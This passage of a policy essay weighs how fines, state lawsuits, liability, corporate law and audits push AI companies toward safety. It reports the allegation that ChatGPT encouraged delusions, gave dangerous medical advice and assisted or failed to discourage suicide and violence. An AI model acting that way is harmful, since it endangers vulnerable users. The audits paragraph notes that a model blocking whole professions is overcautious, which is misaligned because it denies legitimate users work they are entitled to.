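The fines are small as well. New York can fine a company up to a million dollars for a first violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A report that a company concealed a serious incident could hurt it much more by damaging trust. Any effect these laws have on companies' behaviour may come largely from concern for reputation, because the laws expose failures that companies could otherwise have kept private.

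Lawsuits can penalise the harm itself. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued in October. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

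Much of this is harm to the person using the chatbot, so it is not misuse, but it shows which failures lead to legal action. A bereaved family may find the whole conversation on a phone, whereas someone who loses money to a fraudulent letter has no way to find out which model wrote it. Liability therefore pushes companies to improve safeguards against harms that leave a record with the victim. A company accused of misrepresenting its product can also respond by either making the product safer or describing it more cautiously.

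Even with perfect tracing, liability would not be enough in the worst cases. A company can't pay more than it owns, and an epidemic could cost many times as much. Damage above that limit costs the company nothing more, so it has too little financial reason to prevent such damage. Insurance could help if insurers examined the safeguards before setting a price, but Anthropic itself doubts that they could cover such an event.

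Corporate law adds a weaker duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Under Delaware law, however, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital that lost its data to a hacker using Claude could not sue to enforce it. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company's long list of risks to investors has no equivalent for the public.

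The Illinois audits could come closest to rewarding safeguards that work, depending on what the auditors examine. If auditors only compare a company's records with its framework, they will certify that the company keeps its promises, even if those promises are weak. To judge whether the safeguards work, auditors would have to attack the product themselves and measure how much an attacker gains over the next-best tool. They would also need to count the legitimate users who are blocked, since otherwise a company could pass by blocking a whole profession.
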